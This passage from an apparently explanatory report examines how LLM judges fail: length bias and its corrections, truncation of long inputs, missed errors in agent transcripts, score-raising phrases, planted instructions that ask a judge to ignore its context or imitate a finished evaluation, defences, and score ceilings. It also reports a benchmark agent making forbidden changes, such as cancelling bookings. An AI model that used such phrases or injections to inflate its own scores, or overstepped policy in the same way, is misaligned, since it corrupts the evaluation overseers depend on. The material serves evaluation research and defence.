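| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

All five judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones in at least 88% of 25 pairs, so none of them simply disliked long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by a net six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The preferences of Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. But Soumik assumed that the expanded answers were no better, and the study's human annotators checked only the formatting pairs.

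The two studies measure different things, so they could both be right. A judge might favour padding in a controlled pair even if length predicts little among natural answers. But the near-zero correlations are suspicious for two reasons. First, the human experts on MT-Bench favour longer answers, according to *InspectorRAGet*, and Norman's judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs that were not ties. Even an unbiased judge with that much agreement should show some correlation with length. Second, the correlations are smaller than chance would normally produce. With 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, yet the largest of the 21 values is 0.0103.

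An error in the analysis could explain this. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and if the analysis reversed the verdicts but not the length differences for the second order, the two orders would cancel each other out. Nothing in the results confirms this, but Soumik made a similar error in an earlier version of his analysis, where he scored the judges by the position of the answer they chose instead of its length. The values changed when he corrected it. He still writes in one of the paper's summaries that every model prefers the shorter version, which contradicts the corrected figures.

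Some trained reward models favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models chose the correct solution to GSM8K problems over an incorrect one. Four of them did worse when the correct solution was verbose than when it was concise. Of these, AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest difference, choosing correctly 56.2% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. DeBERTa, the oldest design, did better when the correct solution was verbose (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%).

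A new judge may therefore favour long answers, short ones or neither. The padding result is the one to use when choosing a judge for training, but all five judges in Soumik's test date from May 2025 or earlier, so a current model would need to be tested separately.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a model for shorter or longer answers could change its score on the AlpacaEval benchmark. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, outputs the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The baseline model has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and rose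 to 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible. If a benchmark's judge is biased, its operators can sometimes correct the scores afterwards.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction x:

p = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γₓ)

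The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number u into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula adds up three terms:

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- φ · tanh(d / s) is the length term. Here d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference varies with length.
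- ψ · γₓ adjusts for the instruction. γₓ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ describes how much this affects the comparison with the evaluated model.

The researchers first estimate γₓ for every instruction using all the models on the leaderboard. They then keep these values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones. Finally, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

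For example, an invented model might have θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, with s equal to 150 words. On the first instruction, its answer is 150 words longer than the baseline's, so d / s = 1 and the length term is φ × tanh(1) ≈ 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61. On the second, the two answers are the same length.

| | Length term | Instruction term | Sum | Predicted win rate | Sum with d = 0 | Length-controlled win rate |
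|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 58% | −0.30 | 43% |
| Instruction 2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 35% | −0.60 | 35% |
| Average | | | | 47% | | 39% |

In the regression, length accounts for the model's apparent win in the first comparison, and the model's overall win rate falls from 47% to 39%.

On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the baseline's range under the concise and detailed prompts to 41.9–51.6%. It moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, up 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell eight places, which fits the authors' suspicion that the developers of those models had exploited the bias. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may also be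 biased.

### When longer answers are better

The regression doesn't identify why longer answers win. Suppose a model writes more than the baseline only when a question asks for many items, and wins those comparisons because it covers more of them. The regression will estimate a positive φ, and setting d to zero will remove wins the model deserved. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want to compare the models as if their answers had equal length.

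*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis that separated the information in an answer from qualities unrelated to its length. The analysis concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the more informative of two answers about an image was misleading in 32% of pairs. Judges scored above 65% on this data, but only slightly above chance when the researchers raised the misleading share to 50%. The judges had relied on informativeness even when the image contradicted the more informative answer.

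Dubois and colleagues tested how badly the correction could fail. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for a model that mostly returns fragments. The corrected win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would win if its answers were longer. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The regression can make the same error with longer answers, by attributing to length wins that came from extra content.

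The results for ordinary concise answers are harder to interpret. After correction, the baseline still scored 8 points lower when told to be concise than with its standard prompt. The shorter answers may have left out useful content, or the correction may not have removed all the bias.

Tasks with known answers offer a better test, because they show whether a correction makes the judge more accurate. *One Bias After Another* tests a correction meant to cancel the length signal inside reward models. For three of the four models that favoured concise solutions, accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose by 8 to 19 points, while accuracy on concise ones changed by less than one point. DeBERTa lost its preference for verbose solutions, but its accuracy fell to about 46% on both kinds, so its earlier 83.7% on verbose solutions had apparently come from length alone.

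So removing the length signal doesn't have to remove the quality signal, at least in arithmetic. It isn't clear whether this holds for essays or advice, where thoroughness is often part of quality. For such tasks, reporting both the raw and the corrected win rate is safer. If the two rates rank a pair of models differently, people should compare a sample of the answers at their original lengths.

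### Remedies in training

Correcting the average score for length doesn't help a policy in training, because the policy learns from individual rewards. Researchers have tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, balancing the preference data by length, and training the reward model to separate length from quality. Rubrics can also make answers longer, because each point added to an answer may satisfy another criterion.

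A length penalty is the simplest of these. Singhal and colleagues added to the reward a term that shrank as the answer approached a maximum length and turned negative beyond it. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because the reward stopped improving. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without a penalty. Some of that loss may reflect length bias in the LLM annotators. A penalty also lowers the reward as much for a useful sentence as for a useless one of the same length.

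Under GRPO, even a small length penalty can have a large effect. If the judge accepts all eight answers to a problem, their rewards differ only in the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the penalty is large or tiny. If the judge rejects all eight, the shortest answer gets the highest advantage, which pushes the policy towards empty answers. Subtracting the penalty only from accepted answers avoids this second problem.

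Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by removing preference pairs until, for each difference in length, the preferred answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one. A reward model trained on such data gains nothing from choosing the longer answer. The table shows the correlation between reward and length, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences, before and after balancing.

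| Data | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but hardly changed it on RLCD. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three, leaving the WebGPT model barely better than chance. Part of this drop may be harmless, since longer answers also tended to be preferred by people or get more upvotes in the test data, but part may come from having fewer pairs to learn from. On Stack, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the standard policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the new policy won only 44%.

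Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the preference data and changed the reward model. A reward model normally ends in a single layer, or head, that outputs one score. ODIN has two heads, one for quality and one for length, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. An added loss pushes the length head's score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head's score not to:

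length loss = |corr(quality score, tokens)| − corr(length score, tokens)

Another loss keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal, so they draw on different features of the answer. After training the reward model, the researchers discard the length head and train the policy using only the quality score.

The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. To avoid favouring long answers, the team compared policies with similar average lengths. Above about 210 tokens, GPT-4 preferred the best ODIN policies to the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even those with a length penalty. Eight students who rated answers from policies of matched length also preferred ODIN.

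ODIN reduced the preference for longer answers but did not remove it. Its reward model was right on 82.4% of pairs when people had preferred the longer answer and on 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one. The gap was 37 points, compared with 47.5 for the ordinary reward model. One likely reason the preference remained is that the length loss measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The difference in difficulty between the two groups may also explain some of the gap.

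Of these remedies, ODIN has the best evidence for reward models that developers train themselves, though its team mainly compared it with length penalties rather than balanced data. Neither ODIN nor balanced data can fix a proprietary judge that developers can only prompt. Soumik tried changing the prompt and combining several verdicts, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding a rubric and swapping the order of the answers, but none of these methods reduced length bias consistently across the five judges.

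## Testing a judge on very long and manipulated inputs

A padding test works only if the judge reads both answers in full and treats them as text to grade. Either condition may fail when the input is a long report, an AI agent's transcript or an answer written to influence the verdict. The judge may receive only part of the text, follow the grading instructions less closely because the prompt is long, or miss an error in the middle. It may also score text unlike its training data unpredictably, or obey an instruction planted in the answer. Each of these problems can give a bad answer a high score even if the judge doesn't favor long answers, and they need different remedies.

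### Text that never reaches the judge

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If a prompt exceeds the window, the service may return an error, or the evaluation code may cut the prompt to fit. Cutting is the bigger risk for false positives, because the judge then grades the answer without seeing any errors in the missing part. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges were less accurate on all three benchmarks when the researchers had to cut the prompt to fit. The drop was often large for models with short windows. Examples that need cutting may also be harder to judge, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop.

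Rejected prompts are easier to notice, but they can distort a comparison of judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results on LongRewardBench, where each item pairs a long context with two candidate responses. Two models with 32,000-token windows, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, were each right on just under 46% of all items, but on 73.8% and 70.4% of the items they answered. A third model, Clef-flash, was right on only 43.9% of the items its service accepted, so a larger window alone wouldn't make it a good judge.

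To detect truncation, the tester can compare the number of tokens sent with the number the service reports processing, and ask the judge to copy out the last sentence of the answer.

### Errors missed in a long text

A judge that receives the whole text can still misread it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy also depends on where the answer appears in the text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models, and all three were least accurate when the sentence containing the answer was near the middle. The accuracy of one of them, Jev, which chooses between fixed options, fell to 80.4% there.

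Judging is harder than the fact lookup those models were doing, because a judge must find an error without knowing what the error is. On LongRewardBench, a small model called Kev-4B was right on 78.0% of items at 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points at 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% at every length. Each judge therefore has to be tested to find the length at which it becomes unreliable, which may be far below its context window.

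Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected research reports, surveys, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, with expert judgments of each. Across 32 combinations of judge and prompt, average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. The researchers counted context overflows and refusals as wrong verdicts, so these figures include some prompts that the judge never read.

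They also divided the texts in each dataset into quarters by length and measured four judges' accuracy on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell as length increased on three of the six datasets. On a fourth it peaked in the second-shortest quarter, and the other two showed no consistent decline, so length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Because the quarters contained different texts, even the declines might come from something other than length.

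In one case, a 12,000-token answer spent only a few sentences on the user's question, which concerned a detail of a chemistry simulation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues attribute the judge's higher score to the answer's broad coverage of related topics. The judge may have processed the whole answer without detecting how little it said about the central point.

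The evidence is weakest for the idea that grading instructions lose influence in a long prompt. Chen and colleagues found that judges given both a reference and a rubric were slightly less accurate on average (57.9%) than judges given only a reference (58.7%). The drop fits this idea, but the rubric might also have conflicted with the reference or pushed some prompts over the length limit. A proper test would move the instructions and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

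### Agent transcripts

An agent's transcript can be hundreds of steps long, and the agent's worst error may occupy a single line. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves airline and retail customers and can change their records. An LLM judged each conversation twice and gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with a check of the final database on only 56.2%.

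In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking when it should have refused. The judge passed 10 or 11, depending on what it was shown. Truncation can't explain this, because showing the judge the full transcript made no difference. A stronger judge passed six of the 11. When Im gave that judge the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly, so it had become stricter rather than more accurate.

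A simple program caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. This check requires knowing in advance whether a change was called for, which is possible on a benchmark but rarely in a deployed service. Eleven cases are also too few for a precise error rate. Im cites a separate study in which judges found only 45% of the defects in a transcript when the agent's final answer was correct, which suggests that judges can miss bad steps when the outcome is good.

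A judge that misclassifies 10% to 15% of transcripts can substantially change how agents rank on a benchmark, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested six judging methods on 931 transcripts.

### Phrases that raise the score of any text

A manipulated answer can be short. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used an automated search on a small judge, FlanT5-xl, to find phrases of up to four words that raised the score of whatever text they followed. The phrases that raised scores were mostly unusual words of praise and contained no instruction. They added these phrases to news summaries from SummEval, which has 16 summaries per article, and to replies from TopicalChat, which has six per conversation. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5.

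They then tested the same phrases on three judges that had not been used in the search. The table shows the average overall score before and after adding a four-word phrase.

| Judge | Summaries, before | Summaries, after | Replies, before | Replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (used in the search) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama2-7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
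| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

On FlanT5-xl, the phrase raised almost any summary's score close to the maximum and gave it an average rank of 1.03 out of 16. When transferred to the other judges, the phrases raised Llama2-7B's scores, hardly affected Mistral-7B's overall scores and lowered GPT-3.5's. However, a three-word version raised GPT-3.5's average score for replies from 2.57 to 3.61, and Mistral-7B's scores rose from 2.01 to 3.27 when it judged only how well a reply continued the conversation.

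Only one average score from an unseen judge is near 5, although the paper's abstract contains the stronger claim that transferred phrases produce maximum scores whatever the text. That average is GPT-3.5's score for how well replies continue the conversation, and the paper has the same figures for FlanT5-xl on that test, probably because of a copying error. But an attacked reply can rank first without getting the maximum score. Llama2-7B gave attacked replies an average score of 3.09, and their average rank was still 1.09 out of six.

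Pairwise comparison was much harder to manipulate. The best four-word phrases found specifically for this format raised a text's average chance of winning on FlanT5-xl from 50% to between 51% and 57%. This may be because the judge compares each pair in both orders. The phrase has to make the judge more likely to answer "A" when the attacked text comes first, and less likely when it comes second. A phrase that raises an absolute score only has to make the judge more likely to answer "5".

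Raina and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the attacked text in one position. The judge became only slightly easier to fool, if at all, so judging in both orders can't explain most of the difference. They also suggest that the competing text gives the judge something to measure the attacked text against, and that an attack phrase has to work whatever the competing text is, but they did not test this directly. Comparison also requires more judgments than absolute scoring, with 16 summaries needing 240 comparisons in both orders but only 16 absolute scores.

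The phrases may work because they are unlike the judge's training text, so the search finds inputs that the judge handles poorly and happens to score highly. UniEval, a scorer fine-tuned to assess summaries, fits this explanation. When the researchers searched for phrases that would fool UniEval directly, the phrases they found lowered the overall score it gave from 0.80 to 0.73, although the fluency score rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.77.

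If the phrases are unusual, a language model should be able to detect them by their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. With the best threshold, this filter had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.70 and 0.82. Half of the test texts contained a phrase, so flagging every text would give an F1 score of 0.67. The filter was useful on dialogue replies, but on some summaries it was hardly better than flagging everything.

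### Instructions planted in answers

An answer can also address the judge directly, which security researchers call prompt injection. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test framework, RobustJudge, to compare 15 attacks and eight defences across 13 models. For each task they generated a deliberately poor answer, checked by hand that it was poor, and measured whether an attack improved its score or made it beat a good reference answer.

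Eight of the attacks insert fixed text or make a fixed change. Some tell the judge what to do or tell it to ignore its instructions, some imitate a finished evaluation, and some give false reasoning for a high score. One combines several of these, another empties the answer, and another repeats the answer 128 times. The other seven attacks search automatically for text that raises the score. The combined attack was the strongest against all four judges in the main comparison, which used machine translation. Its success rate was 94.55% when judges gave scores and 51.06% when they compared two answers.

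For the 94.55% figure, an attack counts as successful if the judge's score rises by more than an automatic measure of the answer's quality does. A rise from 2 to 3 out of 10 can count, and so can an unchanged score if the inserted text lowers the quality measure, so the figure is not the share of poor answers that would pass. The 51.06% is closer to a false-positive rate because it measures how often the judge failed to choose the reference, but it includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

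The size of the score change is more informative than the success rate. On average, seven attacks succeeded against GPT-5 82.8% of the time, but they shifted its scores by only about 0.12 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, after adjustment for quality. For gpt-oss-120B the average shift was 0.26, and it reached 0.86 under the attack that tells the judge to disregard its context. Models built for reasoning were not consistently safer.

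Comparing answers protected the judge less here than it did against Raina's phrases, perhaps because an attacker can instruct the judge to pick a particular answer. Three attacks succeeded in 74.0% of comparisons of code summaries, but in only 28% to 31% of comparisons in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where there is less room for opinion about which answer is right.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered as much as the model. An attack that imitates a finished evaluation succeeded against Mistral-7B in 37.5% of comparisons with one widely used template and 96.3% with another. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeded in 0% of comparisons with the second template, which was the worst for Mistral, and 73.3% with a third.

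A template that protects one judge needs to be tested again on any other. Li, Xu and colleagues searched for a more robust template and report that it consistently beat the existing ones, but their results varied by judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new template lowered average attack success to 3.6%, from 9.8% with the best of the three existing templates. On OpenChat-3.5, the judge used in the search, the new template averaged 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the template they started from.

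### The part that length played on PAI-Judge

Li, Xu and colleagues also tried to manipulate PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud evaluation service that scores five qualities from 0 to 10 and gives an overall score. They examined one answer, and the fixed attacks barely changed its scores. Rewriting the answer in response to the scores, while keeping its errors, didn't produce a stable increase either. They then added irrelevant, repetitive text to the end of the rewritten answer.

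The scores now varied widely, even though the errors in the answer stayed the same. On the standard version, the average of the five scores varied between about 3 and 8 as the input grew, reaching 8 at 2,000 characters. On PAI-Judge Plus, the overall score was about 1 at both 1,005 and 1,585 characters, but about 8 at 2,000.

The PAI-Judge result, which the paper describes as a single case, shows that irrelevant text can destabilise a score. It doesn't establish that length fooled the judge. An input of 2,000 characters is at most a few thousand tokens, so it is unlikely to have overflowed the context window, and adding text lowered the scores as well as raising them. The amount of repetition changed together with the length, so either could be responsible. With only one answer tested, some of the change in scores may also be random variation in the service. In the paper's main experiments,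 repeating a translation 128 times was a weaker attack than planting instructions.

### How to run the test

The most useful test puts one known flaw into texts of several lengths, at several positions. The tester starts with short answers that each contain one clear error, such as a wrong dose, and keeps only those where the judge catches it. Any later miss then comes from the surrounding text. The tester adds correct, relevant material to bring each answer to, for example, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and places the error near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. Each length also needs an error-free version as a control.

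With 100 answers, this design takes 1,600 verdicts (1,200 with the error and 400 without) and about 34 million input tokens. It measures each combination of length and position to within about 10 percentage points. For a judge that gives graded scores, the relevant measure is the difference between its scores for the flawed and correct versions. If that difference shrinks towards zero as the text grows, the error is no longer affecting the score.

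A few variations help to identify the cause.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Increase the length in small steps | Misses begin abruptly, and only for errors in the missing part |
| Errors lost in the middle | Move the error | The judge misses it in the middle but catches it at both ends |
| Instructions losing influence | Repeat them after the answer | Misses fall at every position, mainly in long prompts |
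| Text unlike the training data | Swap ordinary added text for odd text of the same length | The score changes although the length and the error don't |
| Answer text taken as an instruction | Swap the planted instruction for a neutral sentence of the same length | The high score disappears |

Pairwise tests should show the judge each pair in both orders, since it can choose by position when the texts are long. On pairs of Chen and colleagues' medical reviews, GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts 55.6% of the time when the order changed, and Kimi-K2.6 23.3%.

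The same approach works for agents. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts with a good transcript and damages it in one of nine known ways, such as adding a call to a tool that doesn't exist, changing the values passed to a tool or padding the transcript with extra steps. For planted instructions, testers can use an existing suite such as RobustJudge instead of writing their own attacks. They should record how often a poor answer crosses the acceptance threshold, because a small rise in its score may not matter.

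### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a length limit, set at a length where the judge still caught the error in the test. The evaluation code should reject longer inputs with an error instead of silently truncating them. The limit will also exclude good answers that need more length. If a policy in training gets zero reward for such answers, it learns to write less. Leaving them unscored avoids this, but their quality then goes unchecked.

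Grading in parts keeps each input short, but it can miss a contradiction between two sections, or a step that is wrong only because of an earlier one. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tried many judge designs for computer-use agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of steps, and settled on putting the whole transcript into one request. False alarms also accumulate when a document is graded in parts. If a judge wrongly finds an error in 2% of correct sections, it will find at least one in about a third of correct documents with 20 sections.

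Reading every part also uses many tokens. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluated summaries of legal cases that often exceed 100,000 tokens. Its agent checks factual coverage directly in the source documents. It used at least 36% fewer tokens than reading everything at once or chunk by chunk, with competitive accuracy.

Evaluators can also require the judge to quote the passage that supports each verdict, then use a program to check that the quotation appears in the answer. This catches invented quotations and speeds up human review. But a real quotation may not support the verdict, and the judge can't quote an error it has overlooked. Quotations can also add a lot of output. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), where models had to mark the relevant passages in documents, the budget limited the larger model to 8,192 generated tokens.

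Li, Xu and colleagues found that marking the answer as data, for instance by putting delimiters around it, didn't work against planted instructions. The table gives their results on machine translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. The last column shows the share of clean answers let through for the two perplexity filters and the LLM detector, and how well clean scores were preserved for the other defences.

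| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Grading instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning added to the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured format with reserved markers (StruQ) | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter on short windows | 21.7% | 40.0% |
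| Separate LLM that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |

Changes to the prompt had almost no benefit or downside. The study reports a reduction of 6.5 points for the structured format, which implies a higher starting rate than for the others. The researchers tested this format without retraining the judge, so a judge trained to ignore instructions inside the marked text might do better. The defences that stopped most attacks also damaged ordinary grading the most. The separate LLM was the best compromise, but it needs an extra call for every answer and blocked a third of the clean ones. None of the attackers knew which defence they faced, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

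## Checking whether the scores still separate good answers from bad

The tests described so far use bad answers that the tester wrote or altered. A judge can pass all of them and still give nearly every real answer the same high score, the state defined earlier as saturation. The average score can't distinguish a true ceiling, where all the answers are good, from a false ceiling, where the judge also gives full credit to bad answers. The phrases that Raina and colleagues appended to summaries could create a false ceiling, but a policy can also reach one with ordinary prose.

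Scores can also hit a ceiling when every answer meets a criterion, even though some meet it better than others. *RuACT* (2026) calls a criterion saturated when all the answers sampled for a question satisfy it. This was true of 35.7% of the 122,768 question-criterion pairs recorded while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. In a separate test, another LLM judge scored answers on saturated criteria from 0 to 1, and its scores differed between answers in 71% of cases. Any variation counted, so some of those differences may be noise. But scores differed in only 29% of cases for criteria that no answer met, so a yes-or-no verdict probably does hide real differences in quality.

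### Four checks

The quickest check is a histogram of the scores, ideally from two judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The scores from two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, while those from two GPT-OSS judges covered most of the scale. Because the solutions were the same, the clustering came from the judges. Somebody should still read the solutions on which the judges disagree, because the histogram doesn't show that the GPT-OSS scores were more accurate.

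Giving the judge a wider scale does little to stop scores from bunching near the maximum. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, on 13 scales. The average score, converted to a range of 0 to 100, was 97.4 on the 0 to 5 scale, 93.3 on the 0 to 100 scale and 93.9 on the 0 to 1,000 scale.

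Scores can also bunch in the middle. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges scored the weakest fifth of a set of exam essays 62 points above human graders on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of both gaps would appear with any two imperfect graders, because the essays people ranked lowest include some they marked too harshly, and those they ranked highest include some they marked too generously.

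The second check is the tie rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that get the same or nearly the same score. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so if 21 of them tie, the rate is 75%. Good answers may deserve to tie, so the rate needs a baseline. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and tied 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied 16.1%. Most of the ties therefore came from the judge's scoring rather than from equally good answers.

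The next check is the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. A wide spread over a whole dataset may only mean that some prompts are harder than others. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers achieved just 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would achieve. Landesberg didn't train a policy, but GRPO also compares only answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figures are the relevant ones for training.

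When eight answers to a prompt all get the same score, they may be nearly identical, or they may differ in ways the judge can't distinguish. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tell these cases apart by measuring how many three-word sequences the answers share and using a text encoder to measure how similar they are in meaning. They treat varied answers with equal scores as a failure of the rubric. That can be wrong when all eight answers are correct, because they can differ in wording and still deserve the same score.

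Inserting known bad answers is the only one of the four checks that tests directly for a false ceiling. The tester copies some of the top-scoring answers and replaces essential content, such as a derivation, with a sentence claiming that it is complete. The same judge then scores the copies with the same prompt. If they also get top scores, the ceiling is false. If they score clearly lower, the judge can detect this defect, but a person should still read a sample of the originals for other defects.

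The inserted answers must be hard to tell from real ones. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had become no better at ranking similar answers.

Scores need to be checked more than once during training. *RARE* (2026) tracked how many of a rubric's original criteria had ever given full credit to all eight answers in a group. That number rose faster later in training.

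### Summaries that all score near the top

Ceilings also make benchmarks hard to use. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose a summarisation model for their company's products, but their judge scored the candidates almost identically. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two private datasets, one of 445 contracts and one of 235 screenshots from bug reports. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored each summary for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and absence of hallucination (invented content).

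The first four rows of the table show the gap between the best and worst models on contracts, on a scale of 0 to 1. The last three show the measures the researchers propose instead.

| Measure | What earns a high score | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | No invented content | 0.002 |
| Understandability | Clear, logical text | 0.025 |
| Faithfulness | No distortion of the source | 0.057 |
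| Completeness | Key information covered | 0.182 |
| Entity preservation | Attributes of people, products and other entities kept | 0.32 |
| Fact preservation | Main facts kept, minor ones left out | 0.34 |
| Question preservation | Main questions answered, minor ones left out | 0.48 |

Public data gave similar results. On 6,440 scientific papers, 973 government reports and 8,565 patents, the average overall scores of five models all fell between 9.00 and 9.55 out of 10, and every hallucination average was at least 9.97. With this many documents, even a small gap between two averages may be reliable, so a narrow range doesn't by itself mean the ranking is wrong. Fahimi and colleagues give no confidence intervals that would show whether these gaps are reliable.

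Their alternative, called the Semantic Scaffold, begins with GPT-4.1 extracting facts, questions and entity attributes from the source document. It labels the facts and questions as main points or supporting details. GPT-4.1 then checks every summary against this fixed list. The fact preservation score, for example, is:

FPS = (main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts)

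One screenshot had four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that keeps two main facts and one supporting fact scores 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.33. GPT-4o's summary kept three main facts and two supporting ones, so it scores only 3/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25. A summary that keeps every fact scores zero. The formula suits a short digest, but the researchers warn against using it alone for documents such as regulatory filings, where details matter.

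The wider gaps on contracts are partly due to GPT-4o, which did far worse than the other models. Without it, the gaps shrink to 0.18 for entities, 0.11 for facts and 0.15 for questions. Completeness, the one ordinary measure with a fairly wide range, also put GPT-4o last. Fact and question preservation spread the scores further apart on this dataset, but they ranked all eight models in the same order as completeness did, apart from one tie.

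The new measures also haven't been compared with readers' preferences, which the researchers name as the next step. On screenshots, human-written summaries scored lower on question preservation than those of any model. This could mean the models write better summaries, or that the measure rewards something people don't aim for.

Fahimi and colleagues conclude that when every model scores near the top, the metric has probably stopped working. For hallucination, though, the high scores may be largely accurate. GPT-4.1 checked individual facts in the contract summaries and judged 95% to 100% of them faithful for every model. The preservation scores don't contradict this, since they measure what a summary leaves out rather than what it invents.

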